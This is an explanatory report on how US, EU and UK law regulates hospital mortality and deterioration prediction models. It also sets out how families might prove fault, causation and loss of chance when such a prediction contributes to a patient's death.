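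Under the second criterion, an input's relevance to patient care needs support from "well-understood and accepted sources", such as textbooks, guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. This could be difficult for machine learning to meet, because it often finds associations that nobody was looking for. The Duke model can learn from the fact that nobody ordered a test, and the CONCERN system relies on nurses' charting. Most clinicians would probably agree that both are informative, but a developer may have to cite published evidence.

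The fourth criterion requires the most work. The FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the model. They should also give clinicians enough detail to judge whether the training data resemble their own patients, and show when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. One of the FDA's examples, a tool trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram, fails because the clinician cannot see which parts of the record it used, how the training cases were distributed or which variables influenced the result. A bare risk score would fail for the same reasons. A model made of many decision trees can still pass, but its developer has to explain more than the score.

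### What the 2026 guidance changed

National Law Review reported that the FDA's 2022 guidance treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific output rather than a recommendation, so the score failed the third criterion. Developers were supposed to offer clinicians a list of options instead. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had imposed conditions that Congress never wrote.

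The FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) considers this unusual for changes of this size. Software that gives a single specific output still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements, a policy regulators call enforcement discretion. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA question-and-answer session held in March, Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirmed that the policy covers software that gives a single risk score where doing so is clinically appropriate.

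Covington and National Law Review both note that the FDA has not explained how a developer should decide whether only one option is appropriate. The question seems easier to answer when the software predicts a risk of death than when it recommends a treatment. A doctor can choose among several drugs, but a list of alternative probabilities of dying would make little sense.

Enforcement discretion is weaker than an exemption. The software is still legally a device, and the FDA could change its policy without a new act of Congress. A hospital should therefore ask the developer whether it believes its product meets all four criteria or only benefits from the policy. The difference may also matter in court, because federal approval of a device can block some injury claims.

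The other important change is that the new guidance excludes software for time-critical decisions under the fourth criterion, whereas the 2022 guidance excluded it under the third. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. This change limits the new policy of enforcement discretion, which covers only software that fails the third criterion alone. An urgent risk score now fails the fourth as well, so it does not qualify.

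The FDA illustrates the limits of the exception with software that predicts cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency would not regulate this software unless it predicted an event in the next 24 hours or also used genetic variants whose relevance nobody had established. The exception requires that a clinician be able to check the recommendation, which she can't do when she has too little time or when an input's relevance is unknown.

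Anyone applying these rules should read the version that the FDA reissued on 29 January, because summaries of the 6 January version can mislead. The earlier text contained a leftover passage that excluded time-critical software under the third criterion. National Law Review suspected an oversight, and the FDA later deleted the passage. Covington wrote that the guidance does not mention AI, as did Gonzalez and Newberger, but the current text mentions it in passing by listing "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a developer might need to describe.

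### Two versions of the example

Suppose the example hospital is considering two products. One uses routine data from admission to estimate the risk of death within 30 days. The other uses hourly vital signs to warn that a patient may deteriorate within hours.

| | Death within 30 days | Deterioration within hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Probably meets it | Fails, because hourly readings are a pattern |
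| 2. Medical information | Meets it if each input has accepted relevance | Fails for the same reason |
| 3. Recommendations | Fails, because it gives a single score | Fails, because it gives a specific output |
| 4. Independent review | Meets it if clinicians can see the basis and have time to consider it | Fails, because the decision is urgent |
| Likely result | A device in law, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements | A device that the FDA regulates |

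The second column is easier because the FDA's list of regulated devices includes sepsis alarms and software that uses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings to detect deterioration.

How the guidance applies to the 30-day score is less certain. The closest example in the guidance is software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help doctors and patients plan before the operation. The FDA would not enforce the device requirements for that software, but it would for software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements and is meant to guide an immediate escalation of care.

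A 30-day prediction covers both the next few hours and the next few weeks, so its regulatory status depends heavily on what the alert is for. An alert that prompts a doctor to discuss the patient's wishes before discharge resembles the transplant software, while one that sends a nurse to the bedside immediately resembles the in-hospital alarm. A hospital can switch from the first use to the second by accident, such as by connecting a score that the developer sold for planning to the rapid-response team's pagers. The developer's reason for not seeking FDA clearance would then no longer apply to the hospital's use.

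The deterioration alert could have a better case for not being a device if it used fewer measurements and left more time for review. Faruq and Deoras explained that software for hospital patients is not automatically a device, that some alerts can meet all four criteria, and that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails the fourth. A developer might argue that a system like Kaiser's, where remote nurses check the record before calling the ward, leaves enough time for independent review. But the FDA has not defined "time-critical" or given an example of a 24-hour prediction that passes. It even lists software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings as a device, partly because of urgency, which is relevant to developers of readmission models.

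A developer that is unsure whether its product is a device can ask the FDA for a formal opinion, and a hospital can ask to see the answer. If the product is a device that the FDA regulates, the developer usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, or apply for a new category if nothing similar exists. In 2024 the FDA cleared eCART, a deterioration score, by the first route and authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore by the second. Developers can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes in advance, which is useful for a model that will need retraining.

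In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on what the agency sees as the "unique risks" of generative AI (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). A discussion paper does not change the rules, and a classifier that only calculates a risk is not generative. The paper could become relevant if a developer adds a language model that writes the explanation next to the score.

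### The label that Washington is removing

Another federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), approached predictive tools through the hospital record systems it certifies. Certification is voluntary, but by 2024 more than 96% of American hospitals used certified software (Mintz, 2024).

In a rule known as HTI-1, ONC required developers of certified record software to show users a set of facts, called source attributes, about the predictive tools they supplied. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to comply, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), and had to write the descriptions in plain language. There were 31 attributes for a predictive tool. They covered:

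- who developed the tool and who paid for it
- what it predicts, for which patients and users, and when nobody should use it
- what data it learned from, how well those data represent different groups, and whether it uses characteristics such as race or age
- how the developer checked it for accuracy and fairness, including on outside data
- how often someone will monitor and update it

People often compared this to a nutrition label. Even at its best, it required developers of record software to supply the facts only for tools they provided themselves, and they could mark some entries, including those on external validation, as unavailable. Still, record-system companies are the most common source of hospitals' predictive models, so the label covered a large part of the market. The example hospital could have used it to check whether a vendor's model was trained on patients with a much higher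 death rate than its own, in which case it should expect more false alerts.

ONC has now decided to remove the label through *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule usually called HTI-5, which appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. The change takes effect on 28 December. HTI-5 also ends the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools, including by watching for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or practices change. ONC had proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria, but the final rule removes 14, revises seven and keeps 39, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

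Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the label during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, and most of what it removes is unrelated to predictive tools.

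A large majority of the people who commented on the label opposed removing it. Some pointed out that its main readers were the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, rather than clinicians at the bedside. This is a good objection, because a committee may read a label once, before it buys a product that will produce thousands of alerts, so how often doctors open the label during care is a poor measure of its value. The objection would be stronger with evidence that committees had rejected or adjusted tools because of what they read, but the requirement lasted less than two years, which left little time to collect it.

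ONC's argument that the FDA is responsible for safety is also incomplete. The FDA does not review tools that meet the four criteria, and it does not intend to enforce its requirements against single-score tools covered by the new policy. Hospitals most needed another source of information about these tools. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal minimum left for many of them.

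Developers still have one reason to disclose most of the same facts. A product that relies on the exception, or on the FDA's enforcement discretion, has to let clinicians review the basis for its output. The information the FDA recommends disclosing for this purpose overlaps heavily with the old label on intended use, inputs, training data and validation. It does not include who funded the tool or how anyone will monitor it. Since the developer normally decides for itself whether the product meets the criteria, nobody checks the information before the product goes on sale. A hospital that wants the full list will have to ask for it in the contract.

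### The duty not to discriminate

The nondiscrimination rule, 45 CFR 92.210, applies to the hospital rather than the developer. It covers any health care provider that receives federal financial assistance, which includes nearly all American hospitals because they treat patients on Medicare or Medicaid. It also covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, whether or not the tool is a medical device or uses AI, so a paper chart for estimating risk counts too.

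Since July 2024, the rule has prohibited a hospital from discriminating on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of these tools. Since May 2025, the hospital must also make reasonable, continuing efforts to find out which of its tools use inputs that measure any of these characteristics. For each tool it finds, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

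Almost every mortality model uses age, and many use sex, so the example hospital has to put its classifier on the list. It does not have to remove age from the model. Older patients die more often, and a model that ignored this would be less accurate for everyone. But the hospital should check whether the classifier's errors affect some groups more than others. If the classifier misses dying patients more often in one group, the hospital should try to correct this and record what it tried.

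When the health department issued the rule, it said that to decide whether an effort was reasonable, it might consider the hospital's size and resources, whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had disclosed about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating its tools. A small rural hospital would not have to do the same statistical work as Duke.

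The duty to search for risky tools covers only those with inputs that measure a protected characteristic. A hospital that checked only whether race was an input would have found nothing wrong with the cost-prediction score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, although the general ban on discrimination could still apply. It is safer to also compare a tool's results between groups.

The duty was still in force in late 2026, when ONC cited the rule as one of the remaining safeguards. A federal court in Mississippi had set aside the wider rule's protection for gender identity in October 2025, but the ruling did not remove the duty to check tools for bias by race, sex, age or disability. There is some tension in ONC's position, however, because the label showed hospitals whether a tool used race, sex or age as an input, which is the first thing they need to know to comply. Without it, they have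 to get the answer from the developer.

### State laws

State legislatures have been much more active than Congress. The law firm Manatt counted 33 laws on AI in health care that 21 states enacted in 2025. Many such laws concern chatbots or insurers' coverage decisions, so a hospital needs to check which apply to bedside predictions.

Texas has two laws that may apply to the classifier. One, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations based on a patient's record, but they must review what it produces and tell the patient that they use it. The other, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose the use of AI in a patient's care, normally by the time the care begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. A Texas hospital that uses a mortality score to plan care would therefore be wise to tell patients that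 it uses one, though not necessarily what their scores are.

California's best-known disclosure law requires a notice only when a provider uses generative AI to write messages to patients about their clinical condition. It doesn't cover a classifier that sends a number to a doctor. If the hospital then used a language model to turn that number into a message for the patient, the law would probably apply, unless a clinician reviewed the message first.

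### The European Union

European device law has no equivalent of the four American criteria. The Medical Device Regulation defines a device to include software intended for the "prediction" or "prognosis" of disease, so both of the example hospital's products would normally be devices, whether or not a doctor can review the output.

Determining the software's risk class is harder. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Read literally, this rule would put nearly every mortality model in class III, because a wrong decision about a very ill patient can be fatal. Official guidance softens the rule by making the class also depend on how much the software influences the decision. A 30-day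 score that only informs the doctor might then be class IIa, and an alert that drives the response to a deteriorating patient might be class IIb. If a hospital used a score to allocate intensive-care beds, it would be hard to justify putting that score in a lower class.

A developer whose classifier is in class IIa or higher needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices. Some products that were in class I under the previous law are still on the market without a certificate, and their makers have until the end of 2028 to get one if they meet certain conditions.

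The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. An AI system that is a medical device counts as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, so most prognostic classifiers on sale will be high-risk. The developer must manage risks throughout the product's life, check that the training data are relevant and sufficiently representative, keep technical records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Hospitals must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months.

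These duties have not started. They were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amendments of 2026 moved the date to 2 August 2028. Systems that the Act lists as high-risk because of their use, including those for triaging emergency patients, must comply from 2 December 2027. A classifier that triages patients arriving in the emergency department may therefore have to comply sooner than one that runs on the wards.

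A classifier already on the market when the duties begin will generally be exempt until its developer makes a significant change to the design. Retraining may count as one, so the safest course is to describe planned changes in the original assessment.

In December 2025 the Commission also proposed revising the device rules to place more software in the lower risk classes and stop most of the AI Act's high-risk duties from applying directly to medical devices. The outcome could affect products planned for 2028. The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals separately with who pays for an injury, so complying with the device rules or the AI Act does not settle that question.

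### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates medical devices under regulations from 2002, which it based on older European directives. Their definition of a device does not mention prediction or prognosis, but the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, tends to treat software as a device if it processes an individual patient's data to guide diagnosis or treatment. Much of this software falls into class I, where manufacturers declare their own compliance. The regulator has long planned to move more software into higher classes, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

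For now, the English health service's safety standards may affect a hospital more than device law does. One standard requires the manufacturer of a health IT system to analyse its hazards. Another requires the organisation that deploys the system to analyse the hazards in its own setting, with a trained clinician overseeing the work. The second standard matters for an alert because many of the hazards, such as an unanswered pager, arise in the hospital rather than in the software.

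### Models a hospital builds for itself

Hospitals build many classifiers for their own use and never sell them. Most of the rules above are written for products that one organisation makes and another buys, so they fit these models poorly.

The four American criteria depend on what the software does, so an hourly deterioration alert fails them whether a company or a hospital built it. However, federal law exempts licensed practitioners who make devices solely for use in their own practice from registering with the FDA, and the agency does not treat a doctor who writes software only for her own practice as a manufacturer. It is unclear how far this extends to a hospital group with thousands of employees. In practice, the FDA has concentrated on products that companies sell, so hospitals have been able to run their own models without its review. This reflects the agency's priorities and does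 not give hospitals a legal right to avoid review. A hospital that licenses its model to others becomes a manufacturer and cannot claim the exemption.

ONC's labeling requirement applied to developers of certified record software, so it did not cover a hospital's own 30-day mortality score. The nondiscrimination rule does apply, because it covers any tool that a hospital uses in clinical decisions. It may be the only federal rule that directly addresses how the hospital's model performs.

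The EU has more explicit rules for in-house devices. A hospital may make and use its own device without a notified body if it follows the general safety requirements, works under a quality management system, publishes a declaration about the device and reviews its experience of using the device. It also must not transfer the device to another legal entity or produce it on an industrial scale, and it must justify why no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' needs at an appropriate level of performance.

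The last condition is the most difficult for a classifier to meet, because companies already sell many similar ones. The hospital's best argument is likely to be local performance. If it tests a commercial model on its own patients and that model misses far more deaths or raises far more false alerts than the in-house model, the hospital has a documented reason to use its own. The ban on transfers is easy to break by mistake, for example if a university hospital shares its model with a neighbouring hospital that is a separate legal entity.

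An in-house device appears to fall outside the AI Act's main route to high-risk status because no notified body assesses it. A hospital could still come under the Act if it built a tool for emergency triage, which is on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses. British law is more lenient, as the 2002 regulations generally do not apply to a device that a hospital makes and uses within the same legal entity.

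Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, proposed in 2026 a separate US framework for models that hospitals build themselves. There is a good case for one, because the FDA's normal review suits a fixed product that a company sells to hundreds of hospitals. A hospital that retrains a model on its own patients every year can measure the results directly, and it may have neither the money nor the staff for a full application. If the FDA enforced its device rules strictly, many hospitals would probably abandon their own models and buy commercial ones that fit their patients less well.

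Patients face the same risks whoever built the model, though, and a hospital that checks its own model may be reluctant to find fault with it. A lighter framework would be easier to defend if hospitals had to register their models, test them on local patients before use and report the results to someone outside the hospital. Without these conditions, the framework would mostly give legal approval to what hospitals already do.

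## Proving that a prediction was wrong and caused harm

A family that sues over a classifier's prediction has to prove both fault and causation, no matter who built the classifier, and the patient's death is not enough to prove either.

### Why one death is not enough

Even when the example hospital's classifier works as intended, about 1.2% of unflagged patients die, or 200 a year. A low predicted risk describes a group of similar patients, a few of whom will die.

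Totals are more informative. If the yearly number of deaths among unflagged patients varied only by chance, it would fall between about 172 and 228 in 19 years out of 20. A count of 260 would suggest that something had gone wrong, but it would not identify the patients who had died because of it.

A family also can't prove an error just by showing that another model would have flagged the patient. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models to estimate whether an ovarian tumour was malignant. They varied the method, the measurements and the hospital that supplied the training data, then applied every model to the same 100 patients. The models performed well overall, but even when each was trained on 10,000 patients, the middle 95% of the estimates for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points on average.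 With a threshold of 10%, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about what to do. This was a diagnostic problem in which 37% of tumours were malignant, and the spread would probably be narrower for a rarer event, but developers of mortality models face the same choices of method, measurements and training data.

In law, a prognostic error is best understood as a fault in how somebody built, supplied, configured or used the model, judged by what they could have known at the time. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, studied 51 court decisions about physical injuries involving software. Claimants struggled when they could show that the software had gone wrong but not how or why.

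### Four faults that a claimant can show

A classifier can be well calibrated across the whole hospital and still underestimate the risk for one kind of patient. Suppose 1,500 of the unflagged patients have kidney failure, and the model gave them an average risk of 2%. It therefore predicted 30 deaths, but 75 of these patients died, a difference far too large to be explained by chance. The family's expert needs the stored predictions and outcomes for all 1,500 patients to find this error, and should have a medical reason for choosing the group before looking at the results. Every patient belongs to many groups, and someone who tests 40 of them at the usual 5% level will find about two that look miscalibrated by chance.

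Wrong or missing inputs are easier to prove. A laboratory may have filed a result under another patient's number, or a software link may have failed to deliver it. In a model that learns from missing tests, as Duke's does, a lost result could make a very ill patient look healthier. The expert can compare the stored inputs with the chart, correct them and run the same version of the model again. If the predicted risk rises from 3% to 14% and the alert threshold is 10%, the lost result explains the missing alert.

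It is harder to show that the threshold itself was at fault. Lowering any threshold would catch some of the patients it missed, so showing that a lower one would have flagged this patient proves little. The family has to show that the hospital had no defensible reason for its choice. Committee minutes and emails with the vendor may show whether anyone weighed missed deaths against false alerts or the hospital kept the default setting. A hospital that recorded its reasons will be hard to fault, even if others would have chosen differently.

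Finally, the hospital may have used a sound model on patients it was not built for, such as running a model for general medical wards on women who have just given birth. The evidence would be the developer's instructions, a description of the patients in the training data, and any local validation. According to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, relying on a tool is harder to justify outside its intended scope, and could be negligent if nobody has validated it for the patient's group. However, Mello and Guha point out that models perform unevenly across groups, which makes it difficult to prove that a doctor should have known the output was unreliable for a particular patient.

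### From the fault to the death

The ordinary test of causation asks whether the patient would probably have avoided the injury if nobody had been at fault. For a missed or ignored alert, the family has to prove three steps:

1. The alert would have fired in time, or staff would have heeded one that did fire.
2. A clinician would then have acted.
3. The action would have changed the outcome.

The claim can fail at the first step even if the expert finds a fault. If a kidney patient's corrected risk is 5% and the alert threshold is 10%, the model still would not have flagged her. An alert might also have come too late to be useful.

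At the second step, the hospital can argue that its staff already knew how ill the patient was, or that they ignored most alerts and would have ignored this one too. Arguing that staff ignored alerts is risky because it suggests that the hospital ran the system badly. English law also does not let a hospital escape liability by arguing that its own doctor would have negligently failed to act.

What a claimant must prove can depend on who the defendant is. In *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, Lord Hoffmann explained that a claimant must prove what the defendant, or someone for whom it is responsible, would probably have done. If the outcome depended on a third party, the claimant may recover for the lost chance that the third party would have acted. The hospital's doctors would normally be third parties in a claim against an outside developer,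 so this step might be easier than in a claim against the hospital. But Lord Hoffmann added that most successful claims of this kind had involved financial loss.

The third step is often the hardest. The Kaiser Permanente study estimated that alerts lowered the risk of death by 16%. If that is right, about 16 of every 100 patients who die without an alert would have lived with one, and the other 84 would have died anyway. A family that relied on this average alone would lose, even though the same estimate implies that the alerts saved hundreds of lives a year.

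Averages generally satisfy the ordinary test only if the negligence more than doubled the risk. Pressman (2026), in *Probabilistic Tort Law*, contrasts two American cases. In one, negligence raised a patient's risk of harm from 15% to between 30% and 35%, and the court awarded full damages. In the other, a rise from 61% to 75% did not meet the test. Evidence about the individual can be stronger than an average. For example, if a patient was bleeding from an ulcer that surgeons routinely repair, an expert may be able to say that she would probably have survived with proper care.

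Uncertainty also grows with each of the three steps. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the alert would have fired, a 70% chance that a doctor would then have acted, and a 60% chance that the treatment would then have worked. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%. Juries seldom do this calculation, and legal scholars disagree about whether they should.

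Some European countries make causation easier to prove. *Explainability matters* (2025) explains that French and Italian courts can infer causation from presumptions that are serious, precise and consistent with one another. German law presumes it when a practitioner has made a gross error that was likely to cause the injury.

### Paying for a lost chance

Under the ordinary test, a doctor who carelessly treats a patient already likely to die may owe the patient's family nothing for the death. The loss of chance rule addresses this problem by compensating patients for a reduced probability of a good outcome.

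Kimiyoshi Matsuyama first told his doctor, Neil Birnbaum, about his heartburn in 1995. Birnbaum did not order the tests that revealed stomach cancer until May 1999, and Matsuyama died that October. A jury found that he had a 37.5% chance of survival when the negligence began. It set full damages for his death at $875,000 and awarded his family 37.5% of that, or $328,125. It also awarded his estate $160,000 for pain and suffering.

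In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the verdict, treating the lost chance as an injury in its own right. The family must still prove that the negligence probably reduced the patient's chance of survival, and needs expert evidence of the chances before and after the negligence. Under the state's model jury instruction, *Loss of Chance*, jurors consider a lost chance only if they find that the doctor was negligent but that the negligence did not cause the death. A 2021 decision overruled *Matsuyama* in part, but on other grounds.

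Suppose negligence cuts a patient's chance of survival from 40% to 25%, she dies, and full damages would be $1,000,000. Of 100 such patients, 60 would have died even with proper care, 15 die because of the negligence, and 25 survive. The negligence accounts for only 15 of the 75 deaths, so her family recovers nothing under the more-likely-than-not rule. They would recover (0.40 − 0.25) × $1,000,000 = $150,000 under the proportional rule in *Matsuyama*.

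Critics of this formula note that only the families of the 75 patients who die can claim for a death. At $150,000 each, they would receive $11.25 million for 15 deaths worth $15 million. Dividing the lost chance by the share of patients who die corrects this and gives each family (0.15 / 0.75) × $1,000,000 = $200,000.

The choice of formula matters more when the negligence has a small effect, as it may in many cases about alerts. In the Kaiser study, 20.4% of patients without alerts died, and a 16% reduction would lower this to about 17.1%. If full damages were $1,000,000, a patient could recover about $33,000 for a missing alert under the Massachusetts formula and $160,000 under the corrected one. Few lawyers would take a $33,000 case that needed several expert witnesses.

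The House of Lords rejected a claim for loss of chance in *Gregg v. Scott* by three votes to two. Malcolm Gregg's doctor mistook a cancerous lump for fatty tissue, which delayed his treatment by nine months. The lower courts took the delay to have cut his chance of surviving for ten years from 42% to 25%. He received no damages because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment.

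Lord Nicholls, who dissented, thought it irrational to compensate a patient for losing a 55% prospect of recovery but not a 45% one. Lord Hoffmann answered that the course of Gregg's disease had a definite cause, even if medicine could not identify it, and that the law deals with such ignorance through the burden of proof. He also objected that changing the rule would upset earlier decisions, including one that denied damages to a boy who had lost a 25% chance of saving his hip joint. Baroness Hale worried that a proportional rule would also apply to claimants who now receive full damages, who would then get only a share. Pressman favours that result and would extend proportional damages to all injury cases.

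Lord Nicholls's argument seems the stronger one for patients at high risk of death, whom a prognostic classifier is meant to find, because the ordinary rule would leave many of their families with no claim for the death, however careless the hospital had been. But a proportional award is only as reliable as the two percentages used to calculate it, and a classifier cannot supply both. A predicted 75% risk of death does not show how much lower the risk would have been with better care.

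Pressman lists 24 American states that use some version of loss of chance, relying mainly on a 2015 survey. Michigan restricts it with a statute that bars recovery unless the lost opportunity was greater than 50%, which was at issue in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Stone v. Williamson* (2008). The rule generally applies only to medical malpractice, and the Massachusetts court expressly limited its decision to such cases. In a product case Pressman describes, a contraceptive device had raised a woman's risk of pelvic disease from 3% to at most 5.7%, and she received nothing. A family that sues a developer may therefore face the ordinary rule even in a state that allows loss of chance against doctors.

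### When the prognosis is too bleak

Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of survival with full treatment, but because of a faulty input, the classifier estimates it at 5%. Her doctors recommend comfort care, her family agrees, and she dies. Her death seems to confirm the prediction, although the prediction may have helped cause it. Even if the family discovers the fault, they recover nothing under the ordinary rule, because she would probably have died with treatment too. Under a proportional rule, they could recover 30% of full damages, but full damages may be low for someone who was already very ill.

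The family also has to show that the prediction influenced the decision. The doctor's notes may record a conversation about her wishes but not the score. Relatives who agreed to stop treatment must convince the court that they would have chosen differently without the prediction. Comparing her with similar patients who received full treatment would help, but if the hospital limits treatment for everyone with a score like hers, its records contain no such patients.

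Outliving a bleak prognosis does not prove that the prognosis was wrong. After Gregg relapsed in 1998, his doctors told him that he could not be cured and gave him chemotherapy only to relieve his symptoms. He was still alive when the House of Lords ruled in 2005. But his own expert had put his chance of long-term survival after the relapse at 10% to 15%, so a few patients like him could be expected to survive. His survival also weakened his claim, because Lord Phillips thought his prospects might by then have been better than the statistics would have given him with prompt treatment.

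### Records and experts

Much of this proof depends on records that a hospital may not keep unless somebody plans for it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* lists most of the records the parties may need after an injury.

| Record | What it can help to prove |
|---|---|
| Inputs and score, as stored at the time | Whether data were wrong or missing, and what the clinician could have seen |
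| Model version and threshold in use | What the same model would have predicted with correct data |
| Alert and override logs | Whether an alert fired, who opened it and how they responded |
| Software updates and fault reports | Whether the system was working properly that day |
| Predictions and outcomes for other patients | Whether the model was well calibrated for the patient's group |

A hospital that retrains its classifier every year and keeps only the latest version may be unable to reproduce an old score. Logs are also imperfect evidence. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* notes that American litigants can subpoena the data behind a medical record, but that vendors log different details and the logs can be inaccurate. A log may show that a nurse opened a page but not whether she read the score.

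Hospitals should keep these records at least until the time limit for a lawsuit has passed. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum, once it applies, will be much too short. In England, for example, patients usually have three years to sue, counted from the injury or from when they learned of it. A court may infer that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to preserve it, but American federal courts can do so for lost electronic records only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them.

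The family will often need a clinician to explain what treatment could have achieved and a statistician to examine the model. Neither side in *Gregg v. Scott* appears to have had a statistician, and Lord Phillips concluded that the lawyers and the Court of Appeal had misunderstood the figures.

In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient data and reliable methods, including when the expert relies on AI. A proposed Rule 707 would apply similar requirements to AI output that a party presents without an expert. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the drafters' example was an AI report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis. After public comment, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the draft to ordinarily require an expert, but did not send it forward for adoption. According to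 LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. A stored score should cause less difficulty if a party uses it only to show what the doctor saw, not to prove how ill the patient was.

American courts do not treat a developer's trade secrets as an absolute bar to disclosing the model. They can let the family's expert inspect it under a confidentiality order, or have the developer run it on inputs the expert chooses. Running it this way is often enough to prove an input error without disclosing any code. The hospital should make sure its licence allows such testing, since it may otherwise be unable to use the model in its own defence.

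Legal protection for quality reviews can be a bigger obstacle. Most American states keep the deliberations of hospital review committees out of malpractice cases, and a 2005 federal law protects certain safety reports hospitals prepare for outside patient safety organisations. These protections generally do not cover the patient's original records, but they may cover an internal report showing that the classifier was badly calibrated for patients like her. The family's expert would then have to repeat the analysis using thousands of other patients' records, if the court allowed access to them.

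The case for this protection is that staff will discuss mistakes frankly only if nobody can use their words against them. That is a good reason to protect interviews after a death, but a weak one for protecting routine calibration tables, which the hospital needs anyway to run the model safely. In 2004, Florida's voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of adverse medical incidents. England has no general privilege for hospital reviews, although a hospital can withhold a report it commissioned mainly for litigation.

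A hospital that finds a fault after a death should correct it without waiting for the lawsuit to end. If it lowers the alert threshold, for instance, federal evidence rules generally prevent the family from using the change to prove negligence.

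## Deciding whether to follow a prediction, and the clinician's liability

A doctor's liability depends on whether her use of a model's output met the standard of care. She usually did not build the model or choose its alert threshold, so a family may prove that the model was faulty and that the fault contributed to a death, and still have no claim against her. According to Mello and Guha, American claimants have to show that her decision to follow or depart from the model was unreasonable. They also found little case law on medical AI.

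### Eight combinations

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital uses AI to recommend a chemotherapy dose. The recommendation may match standard care or depart from it, it may be right or wrong for this patient, and the doctor may follow or override it. The same three distinctions apply to a prognosis if "right" means that it points to the best course of action for the patient.

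| Row | The prediction | For this patient, it is | The clinician | Harm? | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supports standard care | Right | Follows | No | No |
| 2 | Supports standard care | Right | Overrides | Yes | Probably |
| 3 | Supports standard care | Wrong | Follows | Yes | Probably not |
| 4 | Supports standard care | Wrong | Overrides | No | No claim without harm |
| 5 | Departs from standard care | Right | Follows | No | No claim without harm |
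| 6 | Departs from standard care | Right | Overrides | Yes | Probably not, for now |
| 7 | Departs from standard care | Wrong | Follows | Yes | Probably, for now |
| 8 | Departs from standard care | Wrong | Overrides | No | No |

Only rows 2 and 7 are likely to involve both harm and breach. In row 2, the simpler case, a man with pneumonia has falling blood pressure, which would normally be reason to call a senior doctor, and the classifier also flags him. A doctor who leaves him until morning has departed from standard care, and the alert makes her decision harder to defend.

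In row 7, the danger often comes from a reassuring prediction. Suppose a woman has a fever and a racing pulse that would normally lead to blood tests and antibiotics, but the classifier puts her risk of death at 1%. If the doctor skips the tests because of the score and the woman dies of sepsis, a court is unlikely to accept the score as an excuse. A very high score is similarly dangerous if it leads a doctor to stop treatment that other competent doctors would have continued, although the family's damages may then depend on whether the court compensates loss of chance.

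Row 6 fits a prognosis less well than a drug dose. Suppose a patient looks well, the usual plan is to check her every four hours, and the classifier flags her. The doctor keeps to the plan and the patient deteriorates overnight. On the traditional view, the doctor gave standard care and is safe from liability. But most alerts prompt somebody to examine the patient, and no expert would call that a departure from standard care. Row 6 therefore gives better protection to a doctor who examined the patient and reasonably disagreed with the alert than to one who did not examine her.

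### If using the tool becomes standard care

The grid gives doctors a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. This protects them from liability, but it means they don't use predictions that improve on standard care. If following such tools became standard care, the liability outcomes in rows 6 and 7 could reverse.

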